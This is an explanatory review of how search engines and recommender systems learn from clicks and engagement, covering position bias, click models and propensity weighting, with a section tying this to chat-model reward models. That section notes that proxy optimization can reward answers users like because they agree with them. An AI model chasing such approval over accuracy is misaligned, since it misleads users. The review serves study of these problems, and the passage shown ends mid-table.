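# Lessons from Click and Engagement Optimization in Search and Recommender Systems

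## Learning from what users do

Search engines and recommender systems pick a few items from a collection too large for anyone to look through, and rank them. A search engine starts from a query, while a recommender system, such as the one behind the Facebook feed or the YouTube homepage, starts mostly from what the user did before. For more than twenty years, companies have tuned both using data on which links people click, how long they watch, what they comment on, and whether they come back the next day. Developers of chat models now collect similar data, so the lessons from the older systems are worth reviewing.

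### Retrieve, then score

Nearly all of these systems work in two steps, because studying every item for every request would take too much computation. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* puts the number of pages its search engine sorts at hundreds of billions, and the sorting has to finish in a fraction of a second. So a fast, rough step first retrieves candidates. In search, these are pages that match the query, and in a feed, they are recent posts from accounts the user follows or whatever a small, fast model finds. A slower, more accurate model then scores and sorts the candidates. Google's teaching material for developers uses YouTube as its example, where the first step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands and the second picks the ten or so that reach the screen. Fuller accounts, such as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101*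 (2025), add a moderation filter before these steps and a final reordering after them, for instance to keep one topic from filling the page.

The scoring step is where a company's idea of a good result turns into arithmetic. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual form from company posts, engineering papers and leaked documents. At its core is a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

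score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

Each Pr is the probability that this user will react to this item in that way, as estimated by a model trained on past behavior. The weights w set how much each reaction counts. In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a complaint about parking has an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 2, the photo scores higher, 0.22 to 0.16. If the comment weight rises to 10, the complaint scores higher, 0.48 to 0.30, even though nothing about the posts or the user has changed.

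Measured activity of this sort (clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares, messages) is called engagement. When people say that a platform "optimizes for engagement", they mean the sum above, though Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. Real formulas also include penalties for things like probable spam.

### Why behavior was so attractive

There are two ways to find out what a user thinks of an item. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behavior from which someone infers a preference, such as a click or the time spent on a page.

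A system can ask users what they like, and Netflix made a serious attempt to learn from the answers. In 2006 it released 100 million star ratings by half a million of its customers and offered a million dollars for the algorithm that predicted ratings best. But most people don't answer when asked. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002), an early and influential paper on training a search engine from its logs, starts from the problem that searchers are rarely willing to say which results were good. The few who do answer are also an unrepresentative sample. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 study of how people steer their feeds, notes that explicit feedback leans toward the more expressive users.

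Users provide behavioral data without having to fill in anything. For every search, Joachims' system recorded the query, the ranking shown, and the links the user clicked. The result links pointed to an intermediate server, which logged the click and forwarded the user to the page. Joachims called the resulting information "virtually free". The alternative at the time was to pay experts to grade documents.

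It is hard to collect as much data by asking users questions as by recording what they do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them, TikTok has records of more than half a million videos for that one person.

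Behavioral data also comes from users, who know what they were looking for. A paid judge who sees the query "jaguar" has to guess whether the searcher meant the car or the cat.

Explicit and implicit feedback overlap. A "like" is deliberate, but friends can see it, and people press the button for social reasons as well as to show what they think of a post. Some users have also learned that the feed reacts to what they linger on, so they linger or scroll past on purpose, which is closer to giving the system an instruction than to browsing.

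### One click, several explanations

Suppose someone searches for "exercises for back pain" and clicks the top result. The page may have been the best one available. Or the person may have clicked it only because it was on top, since people click higher positions more often regardless of what is there (position bias). Or the headline may have promised a quick cure, and the page turned out to be an advertisement. The log records the same query, page and click in all three cases, but the ranking model should raise the page in the first case, leave it where it is in the second and lower it in the third.

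Missing clicks are no easier to interpret than clicks. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), stressed that passively tracked behavior contains little evidence of what people dislike. The main reason, according to *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025), is that a user who did not interact with an item may never have seen it. Clicks and purchases can also mislead, because some clicks are accidental and some purchases are gifts.

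How much of this is noise depends on the setting. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a study of news recommendation by Lu and colleagues in which more than half of the clicks did not reflect what the reader actually preferred. That is only one study, and news readers often click because of the headline. For web search, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) compared clicks with human relevance judgments in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* and reached the milder conclusion that clicks are "informative but biased". Biased clicks are still useful if the direction of the bias is known.

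### Proxies, Goodhart's law and the A/B test

Click-through rate (clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was shown) is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of a goal it cannot measure directly, such as whether searchers found what they needed.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy that tracked a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. In a simple example, suppose an item's click-through rate is the sum of two unrelated parts, the quality of the content and the pull of the headline, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. If users see only the items with the highest click-through rates, then on average half of those items' lead over the rest comes from quality and half from the headline. Users are still better off than with a random pick, but the gain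 in quality is only half the gain in click-through rate.

When writers notice this, some of them start to work on their headlines, and the spread of the headline part doubles. Its variance is now four times that of quality, so quality accounts for only a fifth of the winners' lead. If the writers spend less time on reporting to work on headlines, quality starts to fall too, and the top-ranked articles can end up worse than before anyone optimized anything.

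Companies check changes to a ranking with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The industry relies heavily on this method. Google says it runs hundreds of thousands of search experiments of all kinds each year.

An A/B test is still subject to Goodhart's law. It shows which version scores higher on the chosen metric within the chosen time. If the metric is clicks, a version that favors lurid headlines will win, even in a statistically sound test. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, gives one to two weeks as the typical length of a test before launch. Users may take longer than that to become disappointed.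 A test that splits the audience also shows little about how writers will react, because they respond to the service as a whole and supply the same headlines to both halves of the experiment.

### From clicks to retention

Ranking objectives have moved broadly from clicks to time spent, then to weighted interactions, then to predicted survey answers and retention. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, then switched to watch time after misleading and sexualized thumbnails had become common. In 2018 Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. More recently, platforms have surveyed a small sample of users about particular items, trained models to predict how everyone else would answer, and added the predictions to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The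 order is loose, and platforms tend to add new objectives to old ones rather than replace them. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

Retention, the share of users who are still active after a stated period, is closer than the rest of that list to what the companies want for its own sake, because a user who leaves sees no advertisements and pays no subscription. Someone who clicks on ten bad videos in an evening and then deletes the app raises the engagement count, but the business loses a user. A company that has to choose therefore has good reason to give up some clicks for more returning users. YouTube made such a trade in 2012. By the company's own account, clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run.

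Retention is hard to use directly for ranking because it is measured for each user, not each item. A person who is still active in March has seen thousands of posts since January, and nobody can tell which of them made the person stay. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds. Cunningham and colleagues sort the resulting goals into four levels. Company-wide targets, such as daily active users, are at the top. Team goals come next, and teams check them over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not get the changes. The metrics used in short launch tests are third, and the predicted clicks in the ranking formula are at the bottom. The claim that a platform maximizes engagement can be true at one of these levels and false at another.

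Optimizing for engagement works fairly well as a way to retain users. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on chronological feeds for long periods spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay, with effects that lasted months or years. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of engagement, since the ranked feeds also included quality terms and much else. There is also no agreed method for finding the weights that would maximize retention. Retention is itself a proxy, since people return out of habit even to things they would like to quit.

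### Chat models

A chat model writes its answer instead of choosing one from a stock, but its training has a step that Joachims would recognize. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments or reactions and expresses the prediction as a score. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x depends only on the difference between the two scores:

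Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then have the chat model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original version. Joachims trained his search engine on statements of nearly the same form, "for this query, this document should rank above that one", but he inferred them from clicks. The reward score is also a proxy. Over-optimization means pushing such a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

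The people who compare a model's answers are often paid raters judging replies to questions they didn't ask. Once the model is in public use, its users can do part of that job. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another attempt, copy the text, continue or abandon the conversation, and return the next day or don't. A developer can train a reward model to predict any of these reactions and add its score to the training objective. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback and a longer conversation is implicit feedback, but both have the familiar ambiguity that the user may have liked the answer because it was correct or because it agreed with them.

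Before mass-market chatbots existed, Vendrov and Nixon argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommender systems could serve as a rehearsal for more capable AI, because they already serve billions of people and gather human feedback of widely varying quality. The essay opened with strong claims about addiction and political radicalization, but in October 2021 they added a note that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". Their comparison does not depend on those claims, but it does depend on what happened when companies optimized for user behavior. This raises two questions. What went wrong with behavioral objectives in search and feeds, and which fixes worked? Do the same failures and fixes carry over to a system that converses with its users?

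## Experiments on how people click search results

A click can have several explanations, but it suggests that the user preferred the clicked result to the unclicked ones above it. People mostly read a list of results from the top down, so someone who clicks the third result probably saw the first two and passed them over. Joachims trained his 2002 search engine on these comparisons, without drawing any conclusion about how good the clicked page was in absolute terms.

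Suppose a search returns five results and the user clicks the third and the fifth. The rule yields five pairs: 3 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 5 beats 2 and 5 beats 4. It doesn't rank 3 against 5, since the user clicked both. A click on the top result yields no pairs, because there was nothing above it to skip.

Joachims had reason to avoid absolute readings of clicks, which had barely distinguished between three ranking methods on LASER, an older search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. People judged the methods to be of substantially different quality, but the average click positions over about 1,400 queries were 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of about one position. Joachims attributed this to users clicking the most promising of the results they look at, however poor those results are.

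Radlinski and Joachims (2006) pointed out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that reversing the whole list satisfies every pair, because each pair places a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one. In the example, the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 agrees with every pair. Joachims had worked around this in 2002 by adding 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked page, each placing that page above a randomly chosen candidate. These kept the learned ranking reasonably close to the original.

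The rule also assumes that users saw the results they skipped, and a click log contains no record of that.

### Where people looked

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) checked the assumption with an eye tracker. They gave 34 Cornell undergraduates ten questions to research, starting from Google, and got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician. The other five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers removed advertisements from the results pages. The students chose their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in their behavior on those pages.

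On average the students read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results almost at once and took longer to reach the third. Attention dropped again after the fifth or sixth, where most screens ended and scrolling began. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the tracker missed the clicked result about one time in ten for the top two positions. The pairs assume that people read the results above the one they click, which is roughly right, though students hadn't looked at a fair number of the results they "skipped".

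The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more, so unequal attention can't explain the gap. Perhaps Google's first result was usually better, or perhaps the students favored it because Google had put it first. Watching people use an unaltered search engine can't separate these explanations, so the researchers changed the order of the results.

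### Swapping and reversing the results

In a second phase, 22 more students answered the same questions. The researchers showed each student Google's results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page of about ten reversed. When asked afterward, no student had suspected that the results had been changed. Human judges who didn't know what order the students had seen rated which results looked more relevant, based on the title, excerpt and address.

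The table covers the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges considered one better than the other.

| Order shown | Position of the better result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If position made no difference, the better result would win equally often in either place. Across both orders combined, it won 34 times out of 36 when it was listed first and 9 times out of 24 when it was listed second. In a longer 2007 article, Joachims and colleagues tested the normal and swapped orders separately and found that, in each, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

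The 2005 paper called this trust bias: users click a high-ranked result because they trust the search engine to have ranked it well. The 2007 article treated the effect of position as established but the role of trust as a conjecture. That seems the better reading, since a student who settles for the first acceptable result would produce much the same clicks. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust* (2007), favored the trust explanation. Their student participants strongly preferred higher-ranked results even when they were less relevant. When the researchers degraded the ranking, the participants examined it more closely but still did worse. Joachims and Granka also worked on this study, so it is not independent confirmation. Glick and Seabright, who worked on the economics of search, also concluded that rank attracts clicks mainly by lending a website the search engine's reputation,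 and only partly by steering attention. The strength of that trust may change over time, as the title of a later eye-tracking study suggests: *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

The students still judged the results for themselves. When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But the results they clicked were also less relevant. On the judges' scale, where 1 is the most relevant result, clicked results averaged 2.10 in the normal order and 2.45 in the reversed order. A click therefore depends on the quality of the other results as well as on position, and it is weaker evidence of quality when it comes from a bad list.

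The second phase produced usable eye recordings from only 16 students, six with the normal order and five with each of the other two orders. They were all about 20 years old, and most students in the first phase already used Google as their main search engine. The statistical tests also count searches rather than people, so one unusually trusting student could supply several of the clicks in the table. The experiment is good evidence that position changes clicks, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

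### How well the pairs matched human judgment

When two judges each preferred one result to another, they agreed on which was better 89.5% of the time, which is a reasonable upper limit for how often preferences inferred from clicks could match a judge's. In the first phase, the pairs from Joachims' rule matched a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs taken only from the last click of a search matched slightly more often, at 83.1%.

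The rule held up when the researchers changed the order of the results. Its accuracy was 79.6% with the swapped results and 83.0% with the reversed ones, and neither differed reliably from the 88.0% in the normal order. This makes sense because a pair appears only when a user passes over a higher result, despite the tendency to favor results near the top.

A different rule lacks that protection. Under it, a clicked result counts as better than the unclicked one directly below it. The rule scored 84.1% in the first phase, higher than Joachims' rule. But its pairs always agree with Google's order, which is usually decent, so someone who blindly clicked the top result every time would still have scored 62.4%. With the reversed list, the rule's score fell to 70.0%.

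All of these figures compare clicks with judgments of the short entries on the results page. When judges opened the linked pages, agreement with Joachims' rule in the second phase fell from 83.1% to 78.2%. The drop is within the margin of error, but one would expect a drop, since users decide whether to click before they see the page.

The 2007 article by Joachims and colleagues also found useful evidence in searches without clicks, which made up about 40% of the searches in the second phase. Someone might search for "oed", click nothing, and then search for "oxford english dictionary" and click a result. In such cases, the researchers inferred that the clicked page was better than the top result of the abandoned search. Judges who read the pages agreed with these inferences 85.4% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.4%). However, the researchers knew which searches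 belonged to the same question, while a company has to guess that from its logs.

### Experiments in live traffic

Position also affects what people click when they search for their own purposes. Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for arXiv, a large archive of scientific papers. Users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of searches. When the researchers moved the fiftieth-ranked result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than the fifth result. Most of these users were academics, who presumably knew what they were looking for.

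Radlinski and Joachims then proposed a way to collect comparisons in which the effect of position cancels out. The search engine divides the results into neighboring pairs and swaps each pair with probability one half. Suppose page A appears just below page B 1,000 times and just above it 1,000 times. Users click A 90 times when A is lower, and click B 60 times when B is lower. Both counts come from the lower position, so A is probably more relevant. No result moves by more than one place, so users hardly notice. The comparisons also no longer all contradict the existing order.

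The method assumes that users respond to how relevant a page is and not to which page it is. This fails if they skip a good page because they already know it. It also assumes that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result just above it does. Radlinski and Joachims proved that, under these assumptions and given enough data, whichever page gets more clicks when shown in the lower position is the more relevant one.

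*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) reports a large live experiment on why a search result's position affects its clicks. The experiment swapped neighboring results on a major search engine and tested which of several explanations best predicted the clicks. Neither the idea that some users click the top result indiscriminately nor the idea that attention simply fades further down the page fitted well. The best explanation for the first few positions was a "cascade", in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result.

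A cascade and fading attention predict different clicks when the top result improves. If every result has a 30% chance of looking worthwhile, a cascade gives the first result clicks from 30% of users, the second 21% and the third about 15%, although all three are equally good. If the top result improves so that it looks worthwhile to 60% of users, the second result drops to 12% even though it hasn't changed. If attention merely faded with position, the second result would keep its clicks.

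People do not always read results in a strict cascade. In the Cornell recordings, students had already looked at the second result in 57% of the cases where they clicked the top one. The cascade model is still a useful approximation for predicting clicks, and the statistical corrections for position bias build on approximations like it.

### Interleaving

A company usually wants to know which of two complete rankings is better. The LASER figures suggest that comparing simple click averages can miss even a large difference. Interleaving avoids this problem by merging the two rankings into one list and crediting each click to the ranking that supplied the clicked result.

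Joachims used a version that merges two rankings so that, wherever users stop reading, they have seen nearly the same number of top results from each. If ranking A lists pages P, Q and R, and ranking B lists S, T and U, the merged list might be P, S, Q, T, R, U. A user who clicks S, Q and T has clicked two results from B and one from A, so B wins that search. If both rankings contain a page near the top, a click on it counts for both. Position helps both rankings about equally, and users cannot favor one by name because all results look alike.

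Joachims trained a ranking on clicks from 260 searches by around 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund, then interleaved it with Google's. The users clicked more on his results in 29 searches and more on Google's in 13, a statistically significant difference. The remaining 46 searches were ties or had no clicks. His ranking also beat MSN Search by 18 searches to 4. His system had the advantage of using the rankings of Google and four other search engines as inputs and adapting them to a small group with similar interests.

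Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims compared interleaving with absolute click measures in 2008 and found that interleaving detected differences in quality that the absolute measures missed. This is probably because each user compares both rankings in the same search, so differences between users and between queries have little effect on the comparison. Google later used interleaving as well.

Random swaps and interleaving show how changing the order of results affects clicks. They cannot show whether the clicked page helped anyone, because a click counts the same whether the title was misleading or accurate. Radlinski and Joachims acknowledged this and suggested also looking at how long users stay on a page. But Joachims and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Belkin in which reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate whether a result was relevant.

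## Statistical models that correct clicks for position

Swaps and interleaving cancel the effect of position by changing what users see. A company with years of click logs would rather leave its rankings alone and correct the clicks afterward, by estimating how often users would have clicked each result if position had no effect. This requires a model of how position and quality combine to produce a click.

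### The examination hypothesis

The simplest model is the examination hypothesis. It holds that users click a result if they look at it and judge it relevant. It also assumes that the chance of looking depends only on the position, and that the chance of judging the result relevant depends only on the query and the result. This gives a product:

P(click on result d at position k) = P(user examines position k) × P(user judges d relevant)

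The examination probability is also called the propensity. If users look at the third position in 25% of searches and would judge the page there relevant 40% of the time, they click it in 10% of searches. "Relevant" here means only that the title and excerpt look worth a click.

Using the average click-through rate at each position as its examination probability overstates the effect of position, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) explain in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*. Search engines put better results higher, so lower positions get fewer clicks partly because the results there are worse. Suppose users look at the second position half as often as the first and find the results there half as appealing. The second position's click-through rate is then a quarter of the first's. Treating this rate as the examination probability attributes the whole drop to position,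 so each click at the second position gets twice the credit it deserves.

### When one result affects the next

The examination hypothesis treats each result as if its neighbors didn't matter. In the cascade model that Craswell and Taylor favored, users reach a result only after passing over everything above it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the chances that the top three results look relevant, then

P(click on the third result) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × r₃

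Chapelle and Zhang of Yahoo give an example from British searches for "myspace". Users clicked www.myspace.com in 97% of searches when it ranked first, but in only 11% when it ranked second, below uk.myspace.com. On average, moving a result from second to first place roughly doubled its clicks, so a model with separate effects for position and page predicted a rate of only 21% at the top. When www.myspace.com ranked second, few users looked at it because uk.myspace.com was already what they wanted.

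The cascade model allows exactly one click per search, but real users often click several results or none, and a click doesn't always end the search.

Chapelle and Zhang's model, a dynamic Bayesian network, separates a result's attractiveness before the click from the user's satisfaction after it. A user who looks at a result clicks it with probability a, its attractiveness. After the click, the page satisfies the user with probability s, and a satisfied user stops. A user who isn't satisfied, whether or not they clicked, goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up. The relevance of a page is a × s, the chance that someone who looks at the result ends up satisfied.

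The log doesn't record satisfaction, so the model infers it from what users do after a click. The inference is simplest when γ is 1, meaning that nobody gives up early. The last click in a search must then be the satisfying one, and the user must have looked at everything above it. Suppose users look at a page with a lurid title 1,000 times and click it 600 times, and 120 of those clicks are the last in their search. Its attractiveness is 0.6 and its satisfaction is 0.2, so its relevance is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. A plainer page gets 300 clicks from 1,000 looks, and 210 of them are last clicks. Its relevance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is higher than the first page's even though it got half as many clicks.

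In tests on 58 million search sessions, the best value of γ was 0.9. The model predicted a 95% click rate for www.myspace.com in the top position, close to the actual 97%. Chapelle and Zhang also ranked pages by the model's estimates alone and compared the order with editors' judgments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their model scored 0.748, the cascade model 0.730, and the model with separate position and page effects 0.705. A conventional ranking function with hundreds of signals scored 0.795.

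The satisfaction estimate contributed surprisingly little to this. Ranking by attractiveness alone scored 0.744, not reliably different from 0.748. One reason may be that the model counted users as satisfied if they clicked a bad page and then went to the next page of results. When the researchers added clicks on next-page links, advertisements and spelling suggestions, the satisfaction estimate made a larger, statistically reliable difference of 1.2%.

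### Weighting each click

These click models estimate relevance separately for each query and page, so they need many searches for the same query. Chapelle and Zhang discarded queries with fewer than ten sessions. The need for repeated searches rules out rare queries and most personal search, where people look through their own email or files.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, train on individual clicks instead. They use inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that users examine the position where it happened. If users examine a position a quarter of the time, a click there counts as four, to make up for the three equally interested users who never looked.

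The proof that this works is short. Let r be 1 if a user would judge a result relevant and 0 if not. The user examines position k with probability pₖ and clicks only if the result is relevant, so the click c equals 1 with probability pₖ × r. The average value of the weighted click is

E[c / pₖ] = (pₖ × r) / pₖ = r

If the examination probability is 0.25, the estimate for a relevant result is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so any single estimate is far from the true value of 1. But the average is exactly 1, and for an irrelevant result it is exactly 0. An estimate whose average equals the true value is called unbiased.

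The same reasoning applies to whole rankings. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate this total for a new ranking from old clicks, they divide each clicked result's position in the new ranking by the examination probability of its old position, then add up these values. Each value is right on average, so the sum is too. Results without clicks add nothing to the sum, so the method doesn't require knowing why users didn't click them. The proof requires every relevant result to have had some chance of being seen, because a page that the old ranking never showed has no clicks to reweight.

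Suppose users always examine position 1 and examine position 3 with probability 0.25. The log contains the following counts:

| Result | Position | Showings | Clicks | Click-through rate | Estimate if position 3 has examination 0.25 | Estimate if it has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A's raw click rate is twice B's, but after the correction B's rate is twice A's. The guarantee depends on accurate examination probabilities. If users actually examine position 3 half the time, the two results are tied, and a company that used 0.25 would wrongly move B to the top.

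Random mistakes by users do less harm. Joachims and colleagues show that, with enough data, the method still finds the best ranking when users sometimes click irrelevant results and skip relevant ones. This requires that users click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and make each kind of mistake at the same rate at every position.

### The price in variance

Large weights also make the estimates noisier. If R is the chance that a user judges a result relevant and p is the chance that the user examines it, the variance of one weighted observation is R/p − R². For a result with R = 0.4, this is 0.24 when everyone examines it and 1.44 when a quarter of users do, so the company needs six times as many showings for the same precision. If 5% of users examine it, the company needs about 33 times as many. In the example above, the standard error is about 0.013 for A's estimate and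 0.038 for B's.

Joachims and colleagues measured this tradeoff with simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection of human-graded pages. About a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant pages. Without a correction, the trained ranking barely improved as clicks were added, because the added clicks had the same skew. With weighting, the ranking approached the quality of one trained on all the human grades. On small datasets, however, the uncorrected version did better because its estimates were less noisy.

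A common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum examination probability to limit how much any one click can count. This makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias. In the simulations, overestimating how often users examined rarely examined positions did little harm, while underestimating it could make the ranking worse.

### Finding the examination probabilities

The most direct way to measure examination is to move the same result between positions. Suppose users click a page 24% of the time when it appears first and 6% of the time when it is randomly swapped into third place. The page's relevance hasn't changed, so under the examination hypothesis, users examine the third position a quarter as often as the first. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every examination probability by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

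Joachims and colleagues did this for a week on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They then trained a ranking on about 7,200 ordinary clicks, corrected for position, and compared it with others by interleaving. The corrected ranking won 87 searches, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned ranking. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without the correction, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences were statistically significant. The correction worked even though the researchers had smoothed their estimates with the overall click rates at each position, which probably made attention seem to fall off faster than it did.

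Swaps were already a compromise between collecting clean data and showing users good results. Clicks are especially valuable in personal search because outsiders usually can't read the documents to grade them. Joachims and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues (2016), who estimated propensities in this setting by showing some users results in completely random order. This gives clean data but makes the search engine much worse for those users.

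Later methods avoid deliberate randomization. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses pages that have already appeared at different positions for the same query, ideally because the company was testing different ranking systems. The ratio of a page's click rates at two positions then estimates the effect of position, as a deliberate swap would.

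Wang and colleagues proposed another method for personal search in 2018, described in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024). It compares results with similar features, so it doesn't need the same document to appear in different positions. It starts with guesses for the probability that a user examines a result and the probability that the result is relevant, then revises them for each result that wasn't clicked. If the guesses are 25% for examination and 40% for relevance, the lack of a click lowers them to about 17% and 33%. The method refits both sets of probabilities to these revised values and repeats until they settle.

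### Trust bias

Joachims and colleagues' result about random mistakes required the same error rates at every position. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) drops that requirement. In its model, trust bias makes users more likely to click an irrelevant result when it is near the top.

Inverse propensity weighting can rank pages in the wrong order even when the examination probabilities are exactly right, because users who examine an irrelevant result are more likely to click it near the top. Suppose all users examine position 1 and a quarter examine position 3. They click every relevant result they examine, and they click irrelevant ones 20% of the time at position 1 and never at position 3. Page C, at position 1, is relevant to 10% of users. It gets clicks from those users and from a fifth of the other 90%, so its click rate is 28%. Page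 D, at position 3, is relevant to 20% of users, and a quarter of them see it, so its click rate is 5%. Dividing by the examination probabilities gives 0.28 for C and 0.20 for D, which ranks C higher even though it is relevant to half as many users.

Changing the weight for position 1 can't fix this in general, because pages there can need different divisors. C's clicks would have to be divided by 2.8, but a page in the same position that is relevant to half of users would be clicked by 60% of all users, so its clicks would have to be divided by 1.2. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that no inverse propensity estimator can correct for trust bias. An affine correction can, because it subtracts the clicks due to trust before dividing. For C, this gives the correct value, (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10.

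The affine correction also has a limit. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) worked backward from existing methods and found that those that reweight logged clicks can be unbiased only if click probability is an affine function of relevance, meaning relevance multiplied by one number, with a second number added. Real users may not behave that way, and no existing approach is guaranteed to be unbiased for every plausible kind of behavior.

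### When the log can't settle the question

Even when a model is correct, more than one set of parameter values may fit the data. Suppose result A has only ever appeared at position 1 and result B only at position 3, with click rates of 20% and 10%. An examination probability of 0.25 at position 3 and a relevance of 0.40 for B fit the log perfectly, but so do 0.50 and 0.20. More searches with the same ranking wouldn't help, because both pairs predict the same click rate. Statisticians say the model is not identifiable from such data.

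Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, trace this problem in click models to Oosterhuis's 2022 paper. They also describe a result by Chen and colleagues showing that pages must move enough to link the positions, but not every page has to appear at every position. If one page appears at positions 1 and 2 and another at positions 2 and 3, the three positions are linked, and the log can determine their relative examination probabilities. If no page links two groups of positions, those groups can't be compared.

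Hager and colleagues extended this to two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One neural network scores a result's content and a second scores its position and other circumstances, such as the user's device. In training, the sum of the scores predicts clicks. When the system serves results, it uses only the content score. Hager and colleagues proved that such a model can work approximately even if each page always appears at the same position, as long as pages with similar features appear at different positions and the content score can't change sharply between similar pages. This gets harder as the number of features grows, because pages with similar features become rarer.

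In their simulations, models that used page features recovered the true effect of position even though the ranking never changed. A model with a separate relevance value for each page failed until the researchers added some random reordering.

The simulations also helped explain an earlier finding that two-tower models got worse when they learned from clicks on a better production ranking. Hager and colleagues found that the quality of the old ranking does no harm if the new model can represent users' behavior exactly and the log contains enough variation. Otherwise, the old ranking can amplify the model's errors. For example, if the old ranking favors recent news but the new model has no access to dates, the model can wrongly attribute the appeal of recent pages to their position at the top. When the researchers withheld 36 of 136 features from the new model, its estimates of position bias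 were wrong, and less random rankings made them worse. Extra weighting reduced the damage when pages had appeared in different positions, but not when the ranking was fixed.

A company can't easily tell from its logs whether it has this problem. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) replaces single estimates of relevance and bias with distributions, which show how uncertain the estimates are.

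### The test on Baidu's clicks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations, in which researchers generate clicks from a model much like the one the correction assumes. In 2022, Zou and colleagues released Baidu-ULTR, a dataset with clicks from more than 1.2 billion sessions on the Chinese search engine Baidu and expert grades for about 400,000 pairs of queries and pages. They found that four well-known corrections did no better overall than treating clicks as relevance.

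Hager and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because random ordering scored higher on the expert grades than any of the original models, and the original team had used ready-made examination probabilities instead of estimating them for Baidu. So Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, estimated position bias with four methods, which broadly agreed, and retrained the models on about 1.8 million sessions.

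The table shows how well the new rankings matched the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more credit for good pages near the top. All the models used the researchers' own text features.

| How the model learned | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| From each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66, depending on the method |
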